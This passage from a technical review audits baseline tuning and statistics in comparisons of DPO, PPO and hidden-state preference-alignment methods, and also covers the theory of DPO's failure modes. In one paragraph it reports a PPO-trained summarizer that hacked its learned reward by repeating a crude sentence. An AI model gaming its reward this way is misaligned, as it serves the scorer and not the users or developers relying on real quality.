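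√( 1.30² + 1.17² ) ≈ 1.75 points

RAHF-SCIT's lead of 3.76 points therefore has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3 to 7.2, and RAHF-Dual's lead of 3.30 points has an interval of about −0.2 to 6.8. The RAHF and DPO models answered the same prompts, so a prompt-by-prompt comparison would probably give narrower intervals. But these intervals don't include the variation between training runs, and Liu and colleagues had two chances to beat DPO because they tested two versions of RAHF.

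Human ratings show the same pattern. Six volunteers each compared 100 dialogues, which works out to 100 judgments for each of the six pairings of a RAHF version with a baseline. Against DPO, RAHF-SCIT won 41 comparisons, tied 38 and lost 21. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 2% of the time. RAHF-Dual won 35, tied 43 and lost 22, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 11% of the time.

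Liu and colleagues also repeated part of the experiment with Mistral 7B. RAHF-Dual scored 94.19% on AlpacaEval and DPO scored 91.63%, a difference of about two standard errors. The gap was much larger on MT-Bench, where RAHF-Dual scored 6.06 and DPO scored 5.18.

Together, these results make it unlikely that chance alone explains RAHF's lead over this DPO model, but they don't show whether that model was well tuned. The judge and the volunteers read answers from the same DPO run, and a better-tuned run would have produced different answers. The Mistral experiment continued the earlier setup, so it may have put DPO at the same disadvantage on a second model.

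Win rates of 87.44% and 83.68% against the same opponent are roughly 53 Elo points apart. Mahadik and colleagues found a spread of about 295 points between good and bad DPO settings at 4 billion parameters. The models, data and opponents differ, so this comparison can't predict what a search over DPO settings would have gained here, but it does mean that a tuning shortfall large enough to account for the whole lead would not be unusual.

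The audit shows that RAHF and DPO got unequal treatment, but not that RAHF's lead would vanish if DPO were well tuned. No rerun with a tuned DPO appears to have been published. One would be feasible because the code is public and a colleague unfamiliar with the method has already reproduced the RAHF results almost exactly. A fair rerun would give DPO both parts of the data, search its learning rate and β on prompts outside AlpacaEval, and choose RAHF's α and layers in the same way.

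### The PPO and LoRRA baselines

PPO's 44.69% is almost 29 points below SFT on preferred answers. A gap that large usually means something went wrong in training, but here the starting model may be partly responsible. PPO apparently started from the model fine-tuned on HH-RLHF and never trained directly on UltraFeedback's preferred answers. The AlpacaEval table omits that starting model, so readers can't tell whether PPO improved on it.

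The settings also hurt PPO's performance, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and a KL coefficient of 0.2. The three careful recipes from Huang, Ivison, Xu and their colleagues all used higher learning rates and lower KL coefficients, although the coefficients are only roughly comparable between reward models. When Xu and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.2, PPO lost most of its advantage over DPO on dialogue.

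A complete collapse is unlikely, since PPO scored slightly above SFT on MT-Bench and on the six fixed-answer tests. Weak training from a weak starting point better explains these scores. Volunteers preferred RAHF-SCIT to this PPO model in 88 of 100 comparisons and preferred PPO in one. In either case, such a lopsided result is weak evidence about the PPO algorithm itself.

LoRRA (low-rank representation adaptation) is the method from Zou and colleagues that RAHF extends. It trains the same kind of adapter but skips the preference-learning step, so its difference vectors come from a model that has only been prompted with the two instructions. LoRRA scored 4.407 on MT-Bench. A version that used preferred answers without contrasting them with dispreferred ones scored 5.219, and the two versions of RAHF scored 5.506 and 5.736.

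Bad tuning is less likely to distort RAHF's comparison with LoRRA than its comparisons with DPO and PPO, because RAHF took α and its choice of layers from work on LoRRA, and these should suit LoRRA at least as well. The result supports the claim that learning preferences first makes the hidden-state step more effective, but it isn't evidence about whether the whole procedure beats DPO.

### The same checks on three later papers

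Three later papers also compare DPO with methods that work through a model's internal states. *Pref-CTRL* (Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi, 2026) corrects the hidden states while the model is writing. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains small controllers that change the output of a few attention heads, the units through which a model combines information from different tokens. *Disentangling Preference Representation and Text Generation for Efficient Individual Preference Alignment* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) puts preferences into a short list of numbers that steers the language model, and calls this method Latent DPO.

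| | RAHF | Pref-CTRL | Direct Hidden-State Alignment | Latent DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO settings | one configuration | one configuration | released models | copied from the original DPO paper |
| Data | extra split for RAHF | same datasets, plus an outside reward model for Pref-CTRL | not matched | same pairs, plus sampled answers for Latent DPO |
| Starting model | stated to be the same | same | same family and stage as DPO's | slightly different |
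| Main score | raw AlpacaEval 1 | wins against human-preferred answers | differs by task | wins or classifier scores |
| Repeats | single scores | single scores, tested across prompts | one seed, intervals across prompts | single scores |

None of the four papers reports a search over DPO's learning rate and β. How much this matters depends on which method won and what its developers claim.

### Pref-CTRL and an untuned DPO that still wins

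Pref-CTRL extends RE-Control, a method that Kong and colleagues proposed in 2024. Both leave the language model's weights unchanged. A small network, V, learns to predict from a hidden state how highly a reward model will score the finished answer. During writing, the program repeatedly adjusts a correction, u, in the direction that raises this prediction:

u ← u + a · ∇V( s + u )

Here s is the model's current state and a is the step size. Ashrafi and colleagues used 100 of these steps.

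RE-Control trains V only to predict the scores of individual answers. Pref-CTRL adds a Bradley-Terry loss, −log σ( V(s⁺) − V(s⁻) ), where s⁺ and s⁻ are the final states of the chosen and rejected answers. A further term keeps V's prediction for the model's own answer close to its prediction for the chosen one. This term is meant to stop V from overrating unnatural states.

Ashrafi and colleagues tested two models on two datasets, with 1,000 prompts each and three judge models. The table gives win rates against the human-preferred answers, as judged by GPT-5.1. SHP is a dataset of preferences between Reddit comments.

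| Dataset and model | DPO | RE-Control | Pref-CTRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP, Vicuna 7B | 56.3% | 53.5% | 53.7% |
| SHP, Hermes 3 8B | 65.8% | 60.9% | 61.4% |
| HH-RLHF, Vicuna 7B | 81.2% | 73.3% | 74.6% |
| HH-RLHF, Hermes 3 8B | 75.8% | 73.1% | 73.6% |

Across all three judges, DPO beat Pref-CTRL in 10 of 12 comparisons, and its lead averaged 1.8 points over all 12. DPO ran with β = 0.1, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and a small LoRA adapter. Weak tuning of DPO can't explain this lead, because better settings would only have made it larger. A larger lead would also have made it harder to conclude, as Ashrafi and colleagues do, that Pref-CTRL matches DPO.

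The choice of judge matters too. For Hermes on HH-RLHF, DPO led Pref-CTRL by 1.1 points with Llama as the judge and by 2.2 with GPT-5.1, but trailed by 5.6 with DeepSeek. Pref-CTRL also had higher average rewards than DPO on this dataset with both models. But those rewards came from UltraRM, and V had learned to predict UltraRM's scores, so that measure favors Pref-CTRL.

The settings are less of a worry in the comparison with RE-Control. Ashrafi and colleagues reran RE-Control from its official code, with the same step size, number of steps and training for V as Pref-CTRL. The step size and number of steps were similar to those in the original RE-Control work, so they should not favor Pref-CTRL much. When they later varied these two settings for Pref-CTRL on the test set, the values already in use gave the highest rewards, and nearby values gave similar scores.

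Noise is a bigger problem for this comparison. Pref-CTRL beat RE-Control in all 12 comparisons, but by 1.3 points or less in nine of them. Ashrafi and colleagues mark even gaps of 0.2 points as statistically significant. With 1,000 prompts, that gap is a net difference of two prompts, which can't be significant at the usual threshold if each prompt counts as a win or a loss. Pref-CTRL's consistent lead is better evidence than the individual tests, although the 12 comparisons aren't independent, because the judges rated the same answers.

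### Released models as the DPO baseline

Zhang, Guo and colleagues start by measuring which parts of a model support a preference. They set one component's output to zero and record how much the model's advantage for the preferred behavior changes:

effect = C( normal model ) − C( model without the component )

C might be the average log-probability of the preferred summary minus that of the rejected one. A component with a positive effect supports the preference, and one with a negative effect works against it. The procedure scans whole layers first, then the attention heads in the layers with the strongest effects.

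The selected heads get small trainable controllers, which add either a fixed vector or a simple function of the head's output. All other weights stay frozen, and the controllers have between 256 and 16,384 active parameters in total. The training loss has the same form as DPO's, and the reference is the same model with the controllers turned off. A comparison with DPO on matched data would therefore mainly test the effect of where in the model training acts.

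Zhang, Guo and colleagues state that the training data are not matched: their DPO scores come from publicly released models with their own training data, while the controllers were trained on 240 pairs for ConFiQA and 8,192 pairs for TL;DR summaries. ConFiQA is a question-answering test in which the model has to answer from a passage that contradicts well-known facts. The table covers the version in which the controllers stay active throughout the answer.

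| Task and model | DPO | Controllers | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, GPT-J 6B | 62.1% | 61.7% | −0.4 (−3.9 to 3.1) |
| TL;DR, LION Llama 3 8B | 84.7% | 79.1% | −5.6 (−8.3 to −2.9) |
| ConFiQA, Llama 3 8B, contains the answer | 88.9% | 81.9% | −7.0 (−8.7 to −5.3) |
| ConFiQA, Llama 3 8B, exact answer only | 44.0% | 0.0% | −44.0 (−46.2 to −41.9) |
| ConFiQA, Qwen2 7B, contains the answer | 79.3% | 83.0% | +3.7 (2.1 to 5.3) |
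| ConFiQA, Qwen2 7B, exact answer only | 3.9% | 16.3% | +12.5 (10.8 to 14.0) |

The exact-answer rows mostly measure format. In one example the right answer was "Jane Conrad", and the model with controllers added that she was a social worker and activist. Its response counts as containing the answer but not as an exact match. With controllers active only while the model reads the prompt, the exact score on Llama rises from 0.0% to 64.7%, well above DPO's 44%. A DPO model trained on short answers might also score much higher.

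The two summarization results suggest that the quality of the released baseline matters. The controllers matched the GPT-J model but trailed the LION model, which comes from a study by Yu and colleagues (2024) that aimed to find a good alignment recipe. The smaller gap with LION, 1.9 points for the prompt-only version, has an interval that includes zero. Two models are too few to show a pattern, and they also differ in size and starting quality. Still, the results are consistent with part of a new method's apparent strength coming from a weak baseline.

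On IMDb, where the model has to write positive film reviews, the controllers matched DPO's sentiment score at a slightly lower KL divergence per token, about 0.0166 against 0.0183. Zhang, Guo and colleagues tried ten controller strengths, which gives a curve, but the comparison has only one point for DPO. Training DPO with several values of β would give it a curve too, and that curve might reach the same sentiment score at a divergence below 0.0166.

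Adding controllers to a finished DPO model can also help. On GPT-J summaries, they raised DPO's win rate by 6.4 points, with an interval from 3.5 to 9.5, but on LION the gain was 0.9 points and could be chance. The GPT-J result may mean that the controllers do something DPO can't, or that this DPO model could have improved with more ordinary training. Continuing DPO on the controllers' 8,192 pairs would help distinguish these explanations.

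In other respects this is the most careful of the four comparisons. Zhang, Guo and colleagues selected heads and strengths without using test results, and they computed intervals prompt by prompt. They also warn that an interval containing zero doesn't prove two methods equal. But all the controllers used one random seed, so the intervals don't include differences between training runs. The intervals also can't correct for baselines that had different data.

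### Latent DPO and copied settings

Zhang, Bai and colleagues wanted to adapt a language model efficiently to many users with different preferences. Their method first trains an encoder that compresses an answer into a list of 32 numbers, z, and an adapter that feeds z into the language model's attention layers. After this, changing z changes the kind of answer the model writes.

For each new preference, only a small encoder needs training. It learns to produce a suitable z from the prompt alone. For each preference pair, the program samples several values of z and ranks them by

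q( z | x, y⁺ ) / q( z | x, y⁻ )

This ratio is high when z is more typical of the chosen answer than of the rejected one. The program then applies the DPO loss to a higher-ranked z and a lower-ranked one. The savings come from not having to run the large language model during this stage.

The DPO baselines used the settings from the original DPO paper and were trained for one pass over the data. Reusing those settings is especially risky for the LoRA version because the original experiments trained all the weights. The table gives average scores before and after preference training. The scores for IMDb and TL;DR are win rates. DailyDialog is a set of everyday conversations, and its scores are a classifier's probability that the answer has the intended purpose, such as asking a question.

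| Task | LoRA DPO, before | LoRA DPO, after | Latent DPO, before | Latent DPO, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 52.4 | 80.8 | 52.5 | 83.3 |
| DailyDialog | 25.0 | 62.0 | 25.0 | 63.4 |
| TL;DR | 44.9 | 55.1 | 46.7 | 56.0 |

Latent DPO finished ahead on all three tasks, by 0.9 to 2.5 points. On TL;DR, its lead comes entirely from the extra first stage, which let it start 1.8 points higher. DPO then gained 10.2 points, while Latent DPO gained 9.3.

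Latent DPO had a larger lead in a separate human evaluation of 688 summaries, with a win rate of 63.3% against 54.8% for DPO. The standard error of the difference is about 2.6 points, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. But DPO improved on its SFT model by only 2.6 points with the human judges, which suggests a weak run. The GPT-J model in Zhang, Guo and colleagues' comparison gained almost 18 points over SFT on the same kind of task, though with different posts and an AI judge. Zhang, Bai and colleagues' DPO gained about 13 points with GPT-3.5 as the judge.

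PPO ran with a library's default settings for summarization. It did well on IMDb and DailyDialog, where it could use the true scoring rule as its reward. On TL;DR it had to use a learned reward model, and for the preference for entertaining summaries it hacked the reward by repeating the same crude sentence. One such summary got a reward of 5.40, while the human-written one got −0.76. This is a familiar PPO failure, and the usual remedies, such as a higher KL coefficient or an earlier checkpoint, might have helped.

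### Claims about cost and control

Zhang, Bai and colleagues claim similar, not higher, quality with fewer computing resources. They measured resource use with Llama 3 8B on eight GPUs. The totals below are calculated from their figures.

| | One-time training | Each new preference | Total for 4 preferences | Total for 20 preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA DPO | 2.1 hours | 4.27 hours | 19.1 hours | 87.5 hours |
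| Latent DPO | 26.2 hours | 0.63 hours | 28.7 hours | 38.8 hours |

Latent DPO cuts the time for each new preference by 85%, but it saves time overall only with seven or more preferences. For the four preferences in the experiment, it took about ten hours longer. The method would save a lot of time for a service with thousands of users, but it would slow down a developer who wants one generally helpful model.

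DPO's settings have little effect on how long a run takes, so the time saved per preference doesn't depend on good tuning, but the claim of equal quality does. If a tuned DPO scored several points higher, users would have to decide whether the time saved was worth the lower score. Tuning would also add to the time DPO takes, though one search might be enough for many users with similar data.

RAHF takes less compute than PPO because it needs no reward model and generates no answers during training. A saving over DPO is harder to see. RAHF-Dual needs full SFT runs for both a good and a bad model before training its adapter, whereas the DPO baseline needed the good model as its reference and then one LoRA run.

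Methods that act while the model generates text move some of the computation from training to use. In Pref-CTRL, V has about 34 million weights. Running it forward and backward 100 times takes about 13 billion arithmetic operations, roughly as many as a 7-billion-parameter model needs to produce one token. Making all 100 corrections at every token would roughly double the arithmetic for each answer. DPO takes more compute to train, but it adds none to generating an answer once the developer merges its adapter into the weights.

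The controllers in *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* add almost no computation, and users can switch them off or change their strength without retraining. This flexibility is useful even when the controllers score below DPO, but it is not unique to them, because developers can also switch off or scale a LoRA adapter trained with DPO. A direct test of control would vary the strength of both the controllers and the adapter and compare how answer quality changes.

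## Differences between methods that tuning does not remove

Some gaps between methods remain after a fair search over settings. At 8 billion parameters, pairwise losses still scored about 5 points higher than pointwise ones on chat, and PPO beat DPO by an average of 0.7 points when both were trained on the same pairs. A method's loss and the answers it trains on can create differences that no value of β or the learning rate removes. Several papers argue that DPO has faults of this kind, although a better dataset would fix many of them.

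### Answers that no pair covers

Xu and colleagues proved that every solution PPO can reach from a preference dataset also minimizes the DPO loss on that dataset. In the proof, each policy π has an implied reward, β · log (π/π₀). The DPO loss of π equals the reward model's loss for that implied reward, so no policy can have a DPO loss below the lowest loss a reward model could reach. If a reward r reaches this lowest loss, the implied reward of PPO's optimal policy for r is r plus a constant that cancels within each pair, as in DPO's derivation. That policy therefore reaches the lowest DPO loss too.

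Some models that minimize the DPO loss are ones PPO can't produce. In one example, the possible answers are A, B and C, the only preference pair ranks A above B, and the reference model never writes C. A model that writes C 90% of the time and A 10% of the time minimizes the DPO loss, but PPO can't produce it.

This half of the theorem holds only if some answer has a probability of exactly zero, which a language model never assigns. Suppose the reference model gives C a probability of 1% and A and B 49.5% each, with β = 0.1. PPO then reaches the same 90% for C if its reward model scores C about 0.61 points above A and scores B far below both. No pair in the data includes C, so this reward model fits the data as well as any other. In general, if the reference model gives every answer a nonzero probability, each minimizer of the DPO loss is also PPO's optimum for the reward it implies, and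 the two methods have the same set of solutions.

They can still differ in which solution training finds. If each answer has its own adjustable score, a DPO update on this pair raises A's score, lowers B's by the same amount and leaves C's unchanged. When A's score has risen by 3, C's probability has fallen from 1% to 0.1%, so training that starts at the reference model moves away from the bad solution. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) similarly says it is unclear whether DPO could ever output a counterexample by Song and colleagues (2024). But in a neural network the answers share weights, so an update on A and B can also change C's score. This may be why DPO doubled the probability of an unseen answer in Xu and colleagues' simulation, which used small networks.

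Changing β doesn't fix the fault, because the bad solution minimizes the loss for every positive β. A low learning rate or an early stop limits the drift, and a pair that ranks A above C rules out the bad solution. Better coverage also helps PPO. When Xu and colleagues trained on only one part of HH-RLHF, PPO's reward fell from 0.718 to 0.602 and DPO's from 0.615 to 0.544. SFT scored 0.532, so PPO kept over a third of its gain over SFT and DPO about a seventh. They report no search over DPO's learning rate, so its settings may explain part of its weakness.

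PPO can also be more sensitive than DPO to missing preference pairs. After pairs of two unsafe answers had been removed from SafeRLHF, removing pairs of two safe answers as well cut PPO's helpfulness score from 5.88 to −8.04, a much larger drop than DPO's. PPO's reward model had learned only about safety, and the PPO model often refused to answer.

### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

DPO often lowers the probability of the chosen answer along with that of the rejected one. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. It is harmful if the probability moves to much worse answers, but not if it moves to answers that are just as good.

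They showed that it can happen with a single prompt and one-word answers. After SFT, they trained three models with DPO on one prompt at a time. The table gives the chosen word's probability before training and at its lowest point, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen word | Some words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of "yes" |
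| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |

The largest fall in probability is harmless because the probability moved to the same word with different capitalization or spacing. In the harmful cases, the chosen and rejected words have similar meanings.

Razin and colleagues explain this through the vectors that a model uses to turn its hidden state into word probabilities. DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. In an invented example, let the first number in each vector stand for agreement and the second for emphasis, with "Yes" = (2, 0), "No" = (−2, 0) and "Never" = (−3, 2). Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden state in the direction (1, −2). Each word's score changes by the dot product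 of its vector with this direction, which is +2 for "Yes", −2 for "No" and −7 for "Never". "Never" falls further than "No", as intended, but the only score that rises is that of "Yes". Training also changes the vectors, which pushes the score of "No" back up, so the net effect depends on the model.

For longer answers, they derived a similarity score for each pair:

CHES = S⁺ · S⁻ − ‖S⁺‖²

S⁺ and S⁻ are the sums of the hidden states for the chosen and rejected answers. Pairs with higher CHES scores should cause more displacement. Ranking groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs by CHES score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by displacement. Training on pairs with low scores even made the chosen answers more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict displacement.

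Displacement can do serious damage in safety training. Razin and colleagues sampled two answers per unsafe prompt from each of two models already trained as assistants, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, and labeled refusals as better. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. DPO on these pairs lowered Gemma's refusal rate from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, even though the training's only goal was refusal.

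Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop in refusal rates and raised them instead. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less. Changing β or the learning rate is a weaker remedy, because for a single pair it changes the size of the first update but not its direction. Still, the headline results compare different data and losses, not different values of β or the learning rate, so gentler training might have preserved more refusals. The drop is measured against the starting model, so it doesn't depend on how a rival method was tuned.

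### Training on the model's own answers

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, trained models offline and online with the same loss to isolate the effect of learning from fresh answers instead of a fixed set. The loss was IPO, which pushes the margin toward a fixed target. The offline version took its pairs from a dataset. In the online version, the model wrote two new answers and a preference model, trained on that same dataset, picked the better one.

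An 11-billion-parameter preference model was used in place of human judges to relabel the data and score the finished 770-million-parameter models. On all four tasks (summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena conversations), the online version reached a higher peak win rate, and it generally won more often at the same KL divergence from the SFT model. The lead was larger on summaries and helpfulness than on the other two tasks.

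Poor tuning of the offline version probably does not explain the gap. Tang and colleagues varied its learning rate, β and training length and pooled the results, while they ran the online version with one fixed configuration, based partly on earlier tuning for summaries. Taking the best of many offline runs also favors the offline version. However, they never tried an offline β below the online value of 0.1, so a wider search might have narrowed the gap.

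They then tested several explanations. In one test, they saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and used them for offline training. Training on the pairs in their original order would have reproduced the online run, but after the shuffle the offline model barely improved on three tasks and came close to the online result only on Chatbot Arena. A little shuffling did no harm, so the answers should come from a recent version of the model, though not necessarily the current one.

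Offline training still improved only slightly on SFT when both answers in each pair came from a strong online model. Pan, Cai and colleagues found that improving the chosen answers helped DPO a lot, but that was while the rejected answers stayed poor. Two strong answers may differ too little to teach the model much, and they may be unlike anything the SFT model would write.

The offline models identified the preferred answer in a dataset pair with 60% to 70% accuracy. The online models' accuracy stayed around or below 50%, but they wrote better answers. The chosen answers in the dataset became less likely in every run, including the online ones, so this drop, known as likelihood displacement, can occur even when a model improves.

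Offline training improved when the answers came from a model close to the starting one. DPO users can therefore get part of the benefit by collecting new pairs from their own model, and repeating this brings DPO closer to online training. This fits earlier results where iterative DPO matched PPO's safety on SafeRLHF and, with a reliable judge, outperformed single-round online methods. Since the online and offline versions in this experiment both used IPO, the gap between them is evidence for fresh answers, not for PPO's loss. Fresh answers also take more compute, which a comparison at equal KL divergence does not account for.

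### Models that cannot represent the best policy

The derivation of DPO assumes that the model can produce any probability distribution over answers. Real models have far fewer weights than there are possible answers, so they may be unable to represent the ideal policy. In that case, DPO finds the closest fit to the preference data, and Gopalan and colleagues show that this fit depends on how often each pair of answers appears.

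In their example, three answers have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The model has a single adjustable number, θ, and gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely, and it can't raise the first answer's probability without lowering the second's. Suppose nearly all comparisons are between the first and third answers. The first wins σ(1), or 73%, of them, and DPO matches this rate by setting θ to 1/β. This makes the second answer, which is the best, less likely. The table shows the result for β = 1 with unlimited data.

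| Comparisons in the data | θ | First answer | Second (best) | Third | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| Nearly all first against third | 1 | 67% | 9% | 24% | 0.85 |
| Nearly all first against second | −0.5 | 19% | 51% | 31% | 1.20 |
| All three pairs equally often | −0.43 | 21% | 48% | 31% | 1.17 |

In the second row, the average reward stays below its starting value for every positive β. With β = 10 it is 0.97, which is closer to the starting value. Tuning the learning rate can't help because the calculation already assumes perfect optimization. A more balanced dataset does help, as the last row shows. PPO with an accurate reward model would also improve on the starting policy, but the reward model needs enough comparisons that include the second answer to learn that that answer is best.

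Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable offset to each answer's implied reward. The offsets represent the part of the true reward that the policy can't express, and a penalty restricts them to values that shouldn't change the best reachable policy. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B scored 25.4% before training, 27.1% after training on UltraFeedback with DPO, and 39.3% after training on the same data with AuxDPO.

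The 12-point lead alone is weak evidence for the theory, because AuxDPO and DPO shared their training settings, and the best learning rate or β for one may not suit the other. In further tests with 20 random seeds per setting, AuxDPO had a clear advantage when only a small part of the model was trainable, as the theory predicts. But these tests also used the same optimization settings for both methods, and models with fewer trainable weights often need a higher learning rate.

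Limits on the reward model can hurt PPO in the same way. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares DPO with two-stage RLHF, which trains a reward model and then uses it for reinforcement learning. The comparison assumes unlimited data and perfect optimization, and performance is measured as the true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Policy can represent the optimum | Policy cannot |
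|---|---|---|
| **Reward model can represent the true reward** | equal | RLHF equal or better |
| **Reward model cannot** | DPO equal or better | either can win |

If the policy and the reward model have exactly the same limitations, RLHF and ordinary DPO perform equally well, and online DPO, which trains on fresh answers, can beat both. But if only the policy is limited, online DPO does no better than ordinary DPO in some cases. A larger policy or a better reward model would remove these limitations.

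Shi and colleagues argue that the policy has the harder job. A reward model scores a finished answer, but a policy has to choose each token before the rest exists. Its ideal probability for a token is proportional to π₀ · e^(q/β), where

q = β · log( average of e^(r/β) over the reference model's continuations )

Even a simple reward can lead to a complicated q, because q also depends on what the reference model would write next.

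To test the table, they trained the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 Large on safety data and used another GPT-2 model as the source of the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing half of its layers and the reward model by training only its last part. RLHF won with the weak policy and a perfect reward. Online DPO won with the weak reward model, whether the policy was full or weak.

The results fit the theory, but Shi and colleagues write that they did not tune the settings extensively. They also replaced PPO with a simpler regression loss for stability, so the experiment leaves out most of the problems that PPO users face. They cite Xu and colleagues' results on SafeRLHF and code as larger-scale support, but in those experiments Xu and colleagues reported no search over DPO's learning rate and trained DPO on data that suited it poorly.

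With limited data, RLHF may have a further advantage even if both models are large enough. Shi and colleagues studied two-token answers whose reward depends on only k of d features. With n pairs, the reward model's squared error can shrink in proportion to k · log(d)/n, compared with d/n for DPO. If 50 of 1,000 features are relevant, these rates are 345/n and 1,000/n, ignoring constants. Achieving the lower rate requires a search for the few relevant features, which is impractical at scale and isn't part of ordinary reward model training. They also give a bound for a faster method, but it is too loose to prove an advantage over DPO in the range where DPO's limit applies.

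In a practical test with 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs, the reward model learned preferences better than DPO as the data shrank. Both used the same settings, without extensive tuning. More pairs should narrow the gap, and tuning DPO's learning rate separately would show how much of it comes from the method.
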